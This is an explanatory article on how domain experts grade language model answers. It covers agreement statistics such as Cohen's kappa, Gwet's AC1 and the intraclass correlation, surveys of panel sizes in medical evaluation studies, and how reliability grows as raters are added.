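# Using domain experts to grade language model answers: panel size, expertise and agreement between raters

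## What expert panels are for and how agreement between raters is measured

Language models now answer specialised questions in medicine, law and engineering. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but free-text advice about a rare disease or a contract clause is harder to grade because two correct answers may be worded very differently. Researchers and developers therefore ask people who work in the field to grade it. A person who grades answers is a rater, and the raters whose grades researchers combine form a panel. Each thing they grade is an item, usually one answer to one question but sometimes one answer on one criterion, such as safety. Raters work from a rubric, which sets out the criteria and the scale.

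Suppose a patient with a rare disease asks a language model whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and three specialists grade the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. They give it 5, 4 and 3. To get a single grade, the researchers take the mean or the median (both are 4 here). With pass-or-fail grades, they might take the majority verdict or have the specialists discuss the answer until they agree. The researchers then treat the result, called the reference label, as the correct grade for that answer.

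Researchers use reference labels mainly to compare models and to check automated graders, which are language models that grade answers in place of people. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* uses them for both. Three physicians graded answers from several models, and the mean of their three grades became each answer's score. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.77, Phi-4's 3.53 and DeepSeek-R1-8B's 2.64. The paper then checks automated grading methods against the same scores. An automated grader that matches the physicians closely enough can grade thousands more answers without physicians reading them, but any faults in the reference labels will carry over into its grades.

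All of this assumes that three other physicians would have produced much the same labels. Checking that directly would require hiring them, so researchers measure how well their existing raters agree with one another.

### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is the number of items two raters graded the same divided by the number they both graded. For a larger panel, researchers average this over all pairs of raters.

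On the pregnancy question the result is zero, since no two specialists chose the same grade, although each grade was close to the next. One remedy is to count near misses as agreement. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), two physicians agreed if their grades on a five-point scale were within one point of each other. This rule is generous, because two raters who picked grades at random would satisfy it 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible combinations lie within a point). If they used only the top three grades, as raters of good answers tend to, the figure would be 78%. The same researchers also used a stricter measure, whether both physicians saw any error in the item, and corrected that figure for chance.

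Exact agreement can also be high by chance when one grade is much more common than the rest. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two raters who assigned it at random at that rate would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing. They also reanalysed human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations in which people choose the better of two models. Raw agreement was 0.827, and correcting for chance reduced it to 0.478.

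### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa, which applies to two raters, makes that correction explicitly:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is how much it actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater gives each grade. If one rater passes 80% of answers and the other passes 70%, they would both pass an answer by chance 56% of the time and both fail it 6% of the time, so chance agreement is 62%.

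Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is calculated from how often the panel as a whole used each grade.

Both versions treat a 5 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa corrects this by increasing the penalty with the distance between the grades, often with the square of that distance. *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* studied advice on blood-thinning drugs around surgery. Raters agreed least about one model's advice on the type of anaesthesia, where unweighted kappa was 0.393 and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.627, so most of the disagreements must have been small.

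Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Expected disagreement is the average distance between two grades drawn at random from all the grades the panel gave. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, so alpha can be used for unordered categories as well as ordered scales. It also works with any number of raters and with missing grades, which is useful when specialists each have time to grade only some of the answers.

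### When most answers get the same grade

Language models often do well enough that raters pass nearly every answer, and the correction for chance agreement then starts to dominate the agreement score. For example, two raters might each grade 100 answers as pass or fail and agree on 90 of them.

Suppose two raters grade two sets of 100 answers as pass or fail, and in each set they disagree on 10 answers, five each way. In the first set, both pass 88 answers and both fail 2. Each rater has passed 93 answers, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23 before rounding. In the second set, both pass 45 answers and both fail 45, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

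Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three raters classify 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly every trial had randomised individuals, and kappa was 0.042 even though observed agreement was 84%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a constructed example with high observed agreement and a kappa below zero.

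Milder skew has a smaller effect, but it can still reorder results. In the perioperative study, raters judging whether advice was clinically usable agreed on 95% of ChatGPT's answers and 93% of Qwen's, but kappa was slightly lower for ChatGPT (0.857 against 0.861). These figures imply chance agreement of about 65% for ChatGPT and 50% for Qwen. Skew towards failure also widens the gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged the answers of five models, and the gap was widest for two small models that got only 13.6% and 16.6% of answers right.

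For this reason, some authors report a coefficient that defines chance agreement differently. In Randolph's kappa, it is the agreement expected if raters guessed and used every grade equally often, which is always 0.5 for pass-or-fail grades. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement from the observed grades. It is highest when the grades are evenly spread, reaching 0.5 for two categories, and falls as they become concentrated in fewer categories. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1 for ordered scales. The coefficients for the two sets of 100 answers are as follows.

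| Coefficient | 88 joint passes, 2 joint fails | 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In Google's Med-PaLM 2 paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), three physicians graded each of 140 answers on twelve questions, some of them about rare faults such as incorrect comprehension. The authors chose Randolph's kappa over alpha because those faults were so uncommon, and kappa exceeded 0.8 on ten of the twelve questions. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) reports both measures for the same ratings, with Randolph's kappa generally modest and alpha generally poor. Agreement among physicians tended to equal or exceed that of the other rater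 groups on Randolph's kappa, while agreement among health equity specialists did so on alpha.

A melanoma study shows how much the choice matters in an ordinary case. Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, took 151 patients whose treatment a hospital's tumour board (a meeting of specialists from several fields) had already decided. Four language models wrote a recommendation for each patient. Four oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, then rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that the recommendation matched the board's decision. The ratings bunched at the top, with 87% of them a 3 or a 4. From the same ratings, AC2 was 0.704 and alpha 0.633. The gap is much smaller than in the worked example, probably because the oncologists still divided their ratings between 3 and 4, which left some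 variation for alpha to work with. (The study also gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76. Despite the name this is a different statistic, which measures how far a set of scores rises and falls together.)

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked automated graders for Bloomberg's legal research products and favoured AC2 for measuring agreement between raters. They argue that skewed grades inflate alpha's estimate of chance agreement, which makes raters appear to agree less than they do. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer alpha, but they compare it with raw agreement and correlation, so the two papers don't directly address each other's arguments.

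Their 95% example also raises a problem for AC1, though. Two raters who fail 5% of answers at random, without reading any, get a kappa of 0, but Randolph's kappa gives them 0.81 and AC1 about 0.9. A high AC1 on skewed grades is therefore weak evidence that the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Something similar happened in the clinical-trial data, where Zec and colleagues also asked their raters to classify each trial's design. They concluded that the raters lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs and classified too many trials as "parallel", the usual type. Kappa for that question was 0.230 and AC1 was 0.781. The paper recommends AC1 throughout, but here the low kappa reflected a real problem with the ratings.

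How much disagreement between raters matters depends on what the panel is for. In the skewed set of 100 answers, the two raters failed 12 answers between them but agreed on only 2 of those failures. That is a poor result if the aim is to catch dangerous advice. If the aim is to estimate the model's pass rate, the disagreement hardly matters, because both raters passed 93% of the answers. Readers can judge this for themselves when a study reports the raw agreement and the share of answers in each grade alongside its coefficient.

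### The intraclass correlation

When grades are numbers, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It measures reliability: the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between items. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, set out the arithmetic. Each grade is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater, and a remainder. The rater effect is severity, a steady tendency to grade lower or higher than others. The remainder holds a rater's particular reaction to that one item, plus noise. Each part has its own variance, and in the basic form

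single-rater ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remainder variance)

The single-rater ICC describes the grades of one rater working alone, while the average ICC describes the mean grade of a panel. The formula for the average ICC divides the rater variance and the remainder variance by the number of raters, so it is nearly always higher. Readers therefore need to know which one a study reports. The physicians in the rare-disease study had an ICC of 0.852. If that is the average ICC for the three physicians, the reliability of any one of them was about 0.66.

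Kappa and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can differ widely on the same grades. In a study from Ghent, *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) had 31 clinicians check summaries of hospital discharge letters against a long list of yes-or-no questions. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, and the ICC was 0.945. They attribute the contrast partly to skew, since most answers were "yes", and argue that skew lowers kappa and raises the ICC. Averaging seems the likelier explanation, because skew lowers a single-rater ICC much as it lowers kappa, and a reliability of 0.36 for one rater becomes 0.946 for the mean of 31. If so, both figures are right, but the ICC describes the panel's average rather than a single clinician. The 0.36 is the relevant figure for a hospital that plans to have one clinician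 check each summary. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, recommend choosing the form of ICC that matches how people will use the grades in practice.

The other choice is between absolute agreement and consistency. The formula above is for absolute agreement. A consistency ICC leaves out the rater variance, so it ignores differences in severity. Suppose one rater grades four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter colleague grades them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They rank the answers identically but never give any answer the same grade. The consistency ICC is 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77.

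Consistency is enough for comparing models when the same raters grade every model, because a strict rater lowers all the scores alike. It is not enough for a claim such as "nine in ten answers are safe", or when different raters grade different models, since a model could then score lower only because its rater was stricter. Automated graders can also put answers in roughly the right order but score them at the wrong level. Of six automated graders in the Bloomberg study, LLaMA2-70B had the lowest raw agreement with the human grades (26%) but the second-highest rank correlation (0.68). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC), because a consistency ICC clearly above the absolute-agreement ICC reveals a systematic difference between raters.

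The ICC is closely related to the coefficients for categories. Quadratic-weighted kappa estimates nearly the same quantity. In the perioperative study, the two were 0.627 and 0.631 for the anaesthesia advice.

### Answers that are too much alike

Item variance appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ICC, so if the answers hardly differ in quality, the ICC will be low even when the raters' scores are very close.

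In the rare-disease study, the physicians' scores for GPT-4's answers had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, because nearly all the answers were good. For Phi-4's answers it was 1.25. If these were the true spreads in quality, and a physician's grade typically missed the true value by 0.3 points, the single-rater ICC would be about 0.95 for Phi-4's answers and 0.41 for GPT-4's, even though the physicians and the size of their errors were the same.

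The kappa paradox is another form of this effect. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0 in the two sets of 100 answers, the variance due to disagreement is about 0.05 in both. The variance between answers is 0.20 in the balanced set and 0.015 in the skewed one. The single-rater ICCs are 0.80 and 0.23, the same as the kappas.

A low coefficient on a strong model's answers may therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the raters. It does mean that their grades cannot distinguish those answers from one another, which limits their use for ranking. Coefficients are also hard to compare across studies with different mixes of answers, because a panel that grades both weak and strong models will look more reliable than one that grades only the best.

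### What counts as good agreement

Most papers describe their coefficient with a word. For kappa, the usual scale is that of Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff was stricter, advising against relying on results below 0.67 and reserving firm conclusions for those above 0.80. The melanoma ratings had an alpha of 0.633, which counts as substantial on the Landis and Koch scale but is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

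Koo and Li call ICC values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They add that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and that readers should apply these labels to the whole confidence interval. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 has a confidence interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good to excellent".

These scales do not carry over from one coefficient to another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* includes a pair of clinicians whose diagnoses of one personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was moderate by kappa but substantial by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the label for a single dataset can range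 from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, which lets researchers pick the one that makes their rating method look best. The best protection is to choose the coefficient before seeing the grades and to state its exact form.

### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients compare raters with one another, not with the truth. High agreement therefore cannot establish validity, which is whether the grades measure what they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, uses the example of a thermometer whose readings are perfectly repeatable but always two degrees too high.

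Raters can all make the same error, and kappa and the ICC do not detect it. Three physicians who learned a dosing rule that has since changed will all fail an answer that follows the new guidance. Adding physicians with the same training would make the panel's mean steadier but no more accurate, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. The melanoma study had a similar risk because its main rating measured how well each recommendation matched the tumour board's decision. If the board had chosen badly for a patient, all four oncologists would have given a better recommendation a low rating. The oncologists also rated each recommendation against published guidelines, which gives a partial check independent of the board.

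Reliability matters for validity because grades that depend mostly on who did the grading provide little information about the answer. But evidence that a reliable panel is also right has to come from outside the panel, such as from later patient outcomes or from answers with known errors planted in them.

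## Surveys of published studies: how many experts are used in practice

In surveys of published evaluations of medical language models, most panels had five raters or fewer, and many had only one or two.

### Panel sizes

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and used them to propose a grading procedure called QUEST. The median panel had two raters in studies of clinical decision support, where a model helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients. It had three in studies of medical education and in studies of answers to patients' questions, and four in studies of patient education. Only three of the 142 studies had more than 50 raters.

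The smallest panels therefore graded the advice most likely to affect a patient's treatment. Tam and colleagues suggest that cost is the reason, because decision support needs better-qualified raters, who are harder to recruit and more expensive. They also found that studies with more raters tended to grade fewer answers, as one would expect if researchers had a limited budget for experts' time.

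*Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller breakdown for the first year of this research. It also covers 142 studies, all published between January and September 2023 and mostly about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Medical professionals graded the answers in 89 of them. Five of those studies had one rater, 43 had two, 13 had three, three had four, 17 had five or more, and eight didn't give a number. Lee and colleagues concluded that two raters is not an appropriate number and that future guidelines should set a number that makes panels representative, but they did not propose one.

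*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) is the main source for later studies. The review uses "reliability" mostly to mean whether people can trust a model's answers, rather than the reliability of raters. Yang, Ko and Woo searched for studies published between January 2016 and July 2025 and found 71, all from 2023 or later. Their counts add up to 22 studies with one or two raters, 25 with three to five and 21 with six or more. Three studies did not describe their raters clearly enough to classify.

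Panels of one or two experts made up 54% of the expert-graded studies in the 2023 review and 31% of those in the later one. Panels may have grown, but the reviewers also selected studies differently. Lee and colleagues left out dentistry and pharmacy, while Yang and colleagues excluded 105 papers that focused on choosing or optimising a model. In a smaller survey, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 13 of the 24 studies of AI-written health information for patients used small expert panels, typically of two to five people.

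Researchers also use panels to check automated graders. For *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) searched literature from January 2020 to January 2026 and found 49 studies in which a language model graded medical text. They counted the people who helped validate each automated grader.

| People involved in validation | Studies | Share of the 49 studies |
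|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 5 | 10% |
| 5 to 19 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 to 4 | 21 | 43% |
| None | 13 | 27% |

The 36 studies that involved anyone used a median of three people, which Li and colleagues consider too few for stable estimates of reliability in a system that hospitals would use. They recommend adding experts until each new one changes the agreement coefficient by less than about 0.05. This is a sensible way to tell when the estimate has settled, but it doesn't guarantee that the raters agree well, because kappa can settle at 0.3 as well as at 0.8.

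### Reading the counts

The top row of the table includes some raters who are not experts. One of the five studies had 20 subject experts and 20 laypeople, and another had 11 experts among its 21 raters. The row also includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark that drew on 262 physicians.

A study's total number of raters can also differ greatly from the number who grade each answer. If 20 physicians each grade a tenth of the answers, every answer gets two grades. Tam and colleagues describe a study that collected seven grades for each of 2,995 sentences through Amazon's crowdsourcing service but did not report in detail how many people took part. The number of grades per answer determines how much one rater's opinion can change a reference label, while the total affects how well the raters represent their profession. A survey that reports only the total can make answers look well supported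 when each has few grades.

The surveys also overlap, so adding their counts would include some studies more than once. A 2023 study by Wilhelm and colleagues, which compared treatment recommendations from four language models, appears in three of the surveys.

A more basic limitation of the surveys is that they count raters without testing whether a larger panel would have graded the same answers differently, so a common panel size may still be too small. Advice based on the surveys has the same limitation. For QUEST, Tam and colleagues recommend six raters for clinical uses and four for medical education or research, although one of their worked examples asks for at least seven. Their recommended number of answers to grade comes from the 75th percentile of the studies they reviewed, and they seem to have chosen the number of raters in a similar way, with some allowance for clinical risk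 and cost. Six is more than most published studies used, but that alone is not evidence that six is enough, and an easy grading task may need fewer.

### Who the raters are

In 51 of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Five studies used clinicians from several specialties. Nine combined clinicians with other people, such as patients, students or researchers, and three used no clinicians.

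Yang and colleagues warn that a panel from a single specialty may favour that specialty's view, while real treatment decisions often involve several specialties. Three surgeons might all approve an answer that recommends an operation when an oncologist would have started with drugs. Recruiting raters from one institution can make this worse, because colleagues may share local habits as well as training. Tam and colleagues found that studies of tools for clinicians mostly recruited this way.

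Raters also grade qualities outside their expertise. Some studies in the 2026 review asked clinicians whether an answer was empathetic or easy for patients to understand. A cardiologist can judge whether a dose is right, but a patient can better judge whether the explanation makes sense. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (Song, Makhdzir and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch in 24 studies from a search that ran to May 2026. All the material was for patients or the public, but 18 studies relied on health professionals alone and only three involved patients or members of the public.

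The word "expert" covers a wide range of experience. In the review of automated graders, the raters ranged from graduate students to specialists with 10 to 30 years of practice, and six of the 49 studies did not state the raters' credentials. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies from January 2020 to July 2025. In 33 of them, researchers compared a model's output with human labels. Clinicians made the labels in 22 of these studies, trained non-experts such as medical students made them in ten, and one gave no details.

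### How often studies report agreement

Agreement between raters matters most when their judgement is the only standard for a correct answer, which is often the case in this field. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies from a search in October 2023 and found that 64.5% defined good performance subjectively.

Even so, many studies with several raters don't report how well the raters agreed. Tam and colleagues listed the most common statistics across 142 studies and counted only five uses of Cohen's kappa and three of the intraclass correlation. The list leaves out rarer measures, so the number of studies that reported agreement is probably somewhat higher.

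The 2026 reviews found more reporting, but still in a minority of studies. Ten of the 24 diabetes studies gave an agreement statistic. Five described only a process for reaching consensus, and nine did neither. In the paediatric review, 26 studies had more than one person labelling the data, and nine of those reported agreement. (Their task was to produce reference labels, often from clinical records, so it was not always the same as grading a model's answers.)

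A consensus process is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement because it does not show how much the raters disagreed before they talked. Three physicians who initially agreed on 95% of answers and three who agreed on 50% can both reach a single verdict on every answer. A reader would have good reason to trust the first panel's labels more, but could not tell from the final verdicts which panel had agreed more.

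Agreement between experts also helps in interpreting an automated grader's results, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting it before comparing the grader with the experts. Their review cites MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models, where the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of automated graders and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. On Koo and Li's scale, 0.47 is poor, but the clinicians agreed no better with each other, which suggests that the task was hard or the answers were too similar for anyone to grade consistently.

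### Fields outside medicine

All these surveys cover health care, so they don't show what panel size is normal in other fields, such as law or engineering. Individual studies in law use experts in a similar way. *SteuerLLM*, a study of a language model for German tax law, compared its automated grader with human experts on a sample of exam answers, and the Bloomberg study of legal research products also checked automated graders against people. Two studies are not enough to establish a typical panel size for law.

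The medical figures may not apply to engineering or law. Many engineering calculations have an answer that a rater can verify, so raters should disagree less about them than about a choice between two reasonable treatments. Legal advice may be closer to medicine in this respect, but its correctness also depends on the country or state, so a large panel from the wrong jurisdiction would be of little use.

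### One expert or several

Advice on panel size varies even more than practice does. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), part of a guide on Hamel Husain's website, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies use a single expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator". This could be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can consult colleagues but has the final say on what counts as a good answer, so the team avoids long arguments over individual grades. The guide also suggests that a company that seems to need five experts to judge one conversation may have made its product too broad.

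Researchers who study published evaluations usually want at least three raters, who grade independently. Lee and colleagues consider two unsuitable, QUEST recommends four or six, and one statistical test for deciding whether an automated grader can replace people requires at least three. Three raters also always produce a majority on a pass-or-fail question, while two can split evenly.

The two recommendations suit different uses. Many of the choices in building a chatbot are partly up to the company, such as how cautious the chatbot should be and when it should refer a customer to a person. If the expert in charge wants shorter answers and a colleague prefers longer ones, that disagreement doesn't make the expert's grades wrong. The company also mainly needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one, and how strictly the expert grades doesn't matter for that comparison as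 long as it stays the same.

A published study usually makes a broader claim, for instance that physicians would consider 90% of a model's answers safe. One physician's grades can't support that claim because they don't show whether other physicians would agree. Disagreement is also useful information. Li and colleagues argue that when experts still disagree after a structured discussion, researchers should report the disagreement as real clinical uncertainty instead of forcing a consensus.

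The case for a single expert is weaker on questions of fact. If a company's lawyer is mistaken about a filing deadline, they will grade the chatbot's answers about it incorrectly, and there will be no second set of grades to reveal the mistake. hamel.dev allows for several raters in larger organisations and in companies that work across different fields or cultures, and recommends measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Using several raters also makes sense for a small company that wants to assure customers or a regulator that its product is safe, because safety isn't only a matter of the company's own preferences. One expert could still write the rubric and grade most of the answers, while two others independently grade a sample.

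## How reliability grows as experts are added

Whether a second or third expert is worth paying for depends on how reliable one expert's grades are. A second physician adds little if physicians nearly always give an answer the same grade, but if their grades vary widely, averaging several of them cancels out part of the variation. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for the size of the gain in 1910. They used it to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes with more questions, and it also applies to adding raters to a panel.

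### The Spearman–Brown formula

The formula follows from a simple model of a grade:

grade = item's true value + rater error

The "true value" is the average grade the item would get from everyone who might have served on the panel, so it may not be the correct grade. The errors average zero, are unrelated to the true value, and are independent across raters.

Let V be the variance of the true values across items and E the variance of the errors. The reliability of one rater is the single-rater ICC, r = V / (V + E). If k raters grade each item and the researchers take the mean, the true value is still there in full, but the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to E/k. The reliability of the panel's mean is therefore

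R = V / (V + E/k)

Only the ratio of V to E matters, so V can be set to r and E to 1 − r. Multiplying the top and bottom by k then gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability (r) is 0.5, the reliability of the average grade is 0.67 with two raters, 0.75 with three, 0.80 with four and 0.91 with ten. The fourth rater adds 0.05, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

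Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

| Single-rater ICC | Raters needed for R = 0.8 | Raters needed for R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |

At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variance in the panel's mean grades is rater error. If those means have a standard deviation of one point, the typical error is about 0.45 points at a reliability of 0.8 and 0.32 points at 0.9. Raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 2.25 times as many raters (before rounding up), whatever the value of r.

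The most common panel size in the 2023 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed was two raters. A panel of two reaches a reliability of 0.8 only if the single-rater ICC is at least 0.67, while a panel of three needs an ICC of at least 0.57.

The right panel size also depends on which answers are being graded, because r varies with the answers. In the rare-disease study described earlier, r was about 0.95 for Phi-4's answers and 0.41 for GPT-4's. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take one physician for Phi-4's answers and 13 for GPT-4's. A pilot study on a mixed set of answers can therefore badly underestimate the panel size needed to distinguish between a strong model's answers.

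The derivation of the Spearman–Brown formula treats raters as interchangeable, but real experts differ. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that the reliability of a long test still approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives if researchers draw the questions at random from a large pool, even if the questions measure several different things. By the same reasoning, raters can differ in outlook as long as researchers pick them at random from the group they are meant to represent, rather than choosing three colleagues from one department to represent a whole profession.

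Calculating the reliability of a larger panel also requires that more raters of the same kind could exist, at least in principle. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents who rate their own child. It makes no sense to calculate how reliable the ratings would be with ten parents. A disease with only four specialists in the country poses a similar problem, since a fifth rater would have to be a different kind of expert.

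### Checking the formula on real grades

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, report both single-rater and average ICCs. The disease is a rare autoimmune disorder that mainly damages the optic nerves and spinal cord. Three specialists graded 120 answers from six models on five criteria. The single-rater ICC was 0.640 for accuracy and 0.759 for completeness, and the average ICCs were 0.842 and 0.904. The formula gives the reported average ICC to three decimal places for all five criteria.

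The match checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence for the model, because statistical software calculates both ICCs from the same quantities. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, which used human ratings of chimpanzees' personalities, gives one version of the two definitions, and the second follows from the first with a few lines of algebra. The results are still useful for planning. Three specialists were enough for a reliability of 0.9 on completeness. The single-rater ICC was only 0.535 on "humanity", which covered attention to the patient's feelings and dignity, so reaching 0.9 would take eight specialists.

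A better check is to form smaller panels from a large one. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays graded 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using a rubric based on the US intelligence community's standards for good analysis. The single-rater ICC was 0.366. The researchers then calculated the average ICC for every possible panel and took the mean for each panel size.

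| Raters | Mean of the average ICCs | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

The formula is slightly too optimistic for the smallest panels. The likely reason is that its curve flattens as r rises, so pairs who agree unusually badly lower the mean more than pairs who agree unusually well raise it. The bigger lesson is how much the pairs differed, with a 95% interval from 0.196 to 0.799. The formula describes a typical panel, and a study that happens to recruit an unlucky pair could do far worse. (All the small panels came from the same 15 people, so the exercise can't show how well the formula predicts the effect of recruiting someone new.)

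Uncertainty about r also makes the required panel size uncertain. Even with 15 raters, the confidence interval for the single-rater ICC ran from 0.268 to 0.495. On the central estimate, a panel would need seven raters to reach a reliability of 0.8, but the number ranges from five to eleven across the interval.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, but the reliability three raters achieved, 0.608, is only moderate on Koo and Li's scale. They also found that dropping one criterion, on the use of visual information, raised the reliability of three raters to 0.759, almost as high as six raters achieved with the full rubric.

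### Majority votes on pass-or-fail grades

Suppose a panel grades answers pass or fail by majority vote, each rater is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In a panel of three, all three raters are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

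| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Under the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is right more often than not. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. For example, if only 40% of physicians know about a change in a guideline, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict about an answer that depends on it.

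Adding a second rater does not improve the accuracy of the final verdict if a coin toss settles ties. With raters who are right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of answers and they split on 32%. A coin toss gives the right verdict on half of the splits, so overall accuracy is still 80%. But the splits show which answers need another opinion. If a third rater grades only those, the result is as accurate as a full panel of three (89.6%), but takes an average of 2.32 grades per answer instead of 3.

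### The parts of rater error

A rater can be wrong in several ways, and a larger panel doesn't help equally with all of them in every use. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains a useful way to classify these errors, taken from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation between professional judgements of the same case.

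Level noise is variation in severity. Pattern noise is a rater's reaction to particular items. A psychiatrist who is wary of medication might mark down only the answers that recommend it, and would probably do so again next month. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing causes such as tiredness or time pressure. The parts add up as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

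In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony says that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects actual performance. If that quarter is a share of the variance in ratings, averaging the ratings of 12 independent reviewers would give a reliability of 0.8.

Researchers can separate occasion noise from a rater's lasting preferences only if raters grade some items twice. In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, a study of advice about jaw surgery, raters regraded 20 of the 60 answers four weeks later, in a new random order. Without repeats, both kinds of error are combined in the ICC's residual variance.

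If k raters each grade an item m times, the error variance of the panel's mean is

severity/k + lasting pattern/k + occasion/(km)

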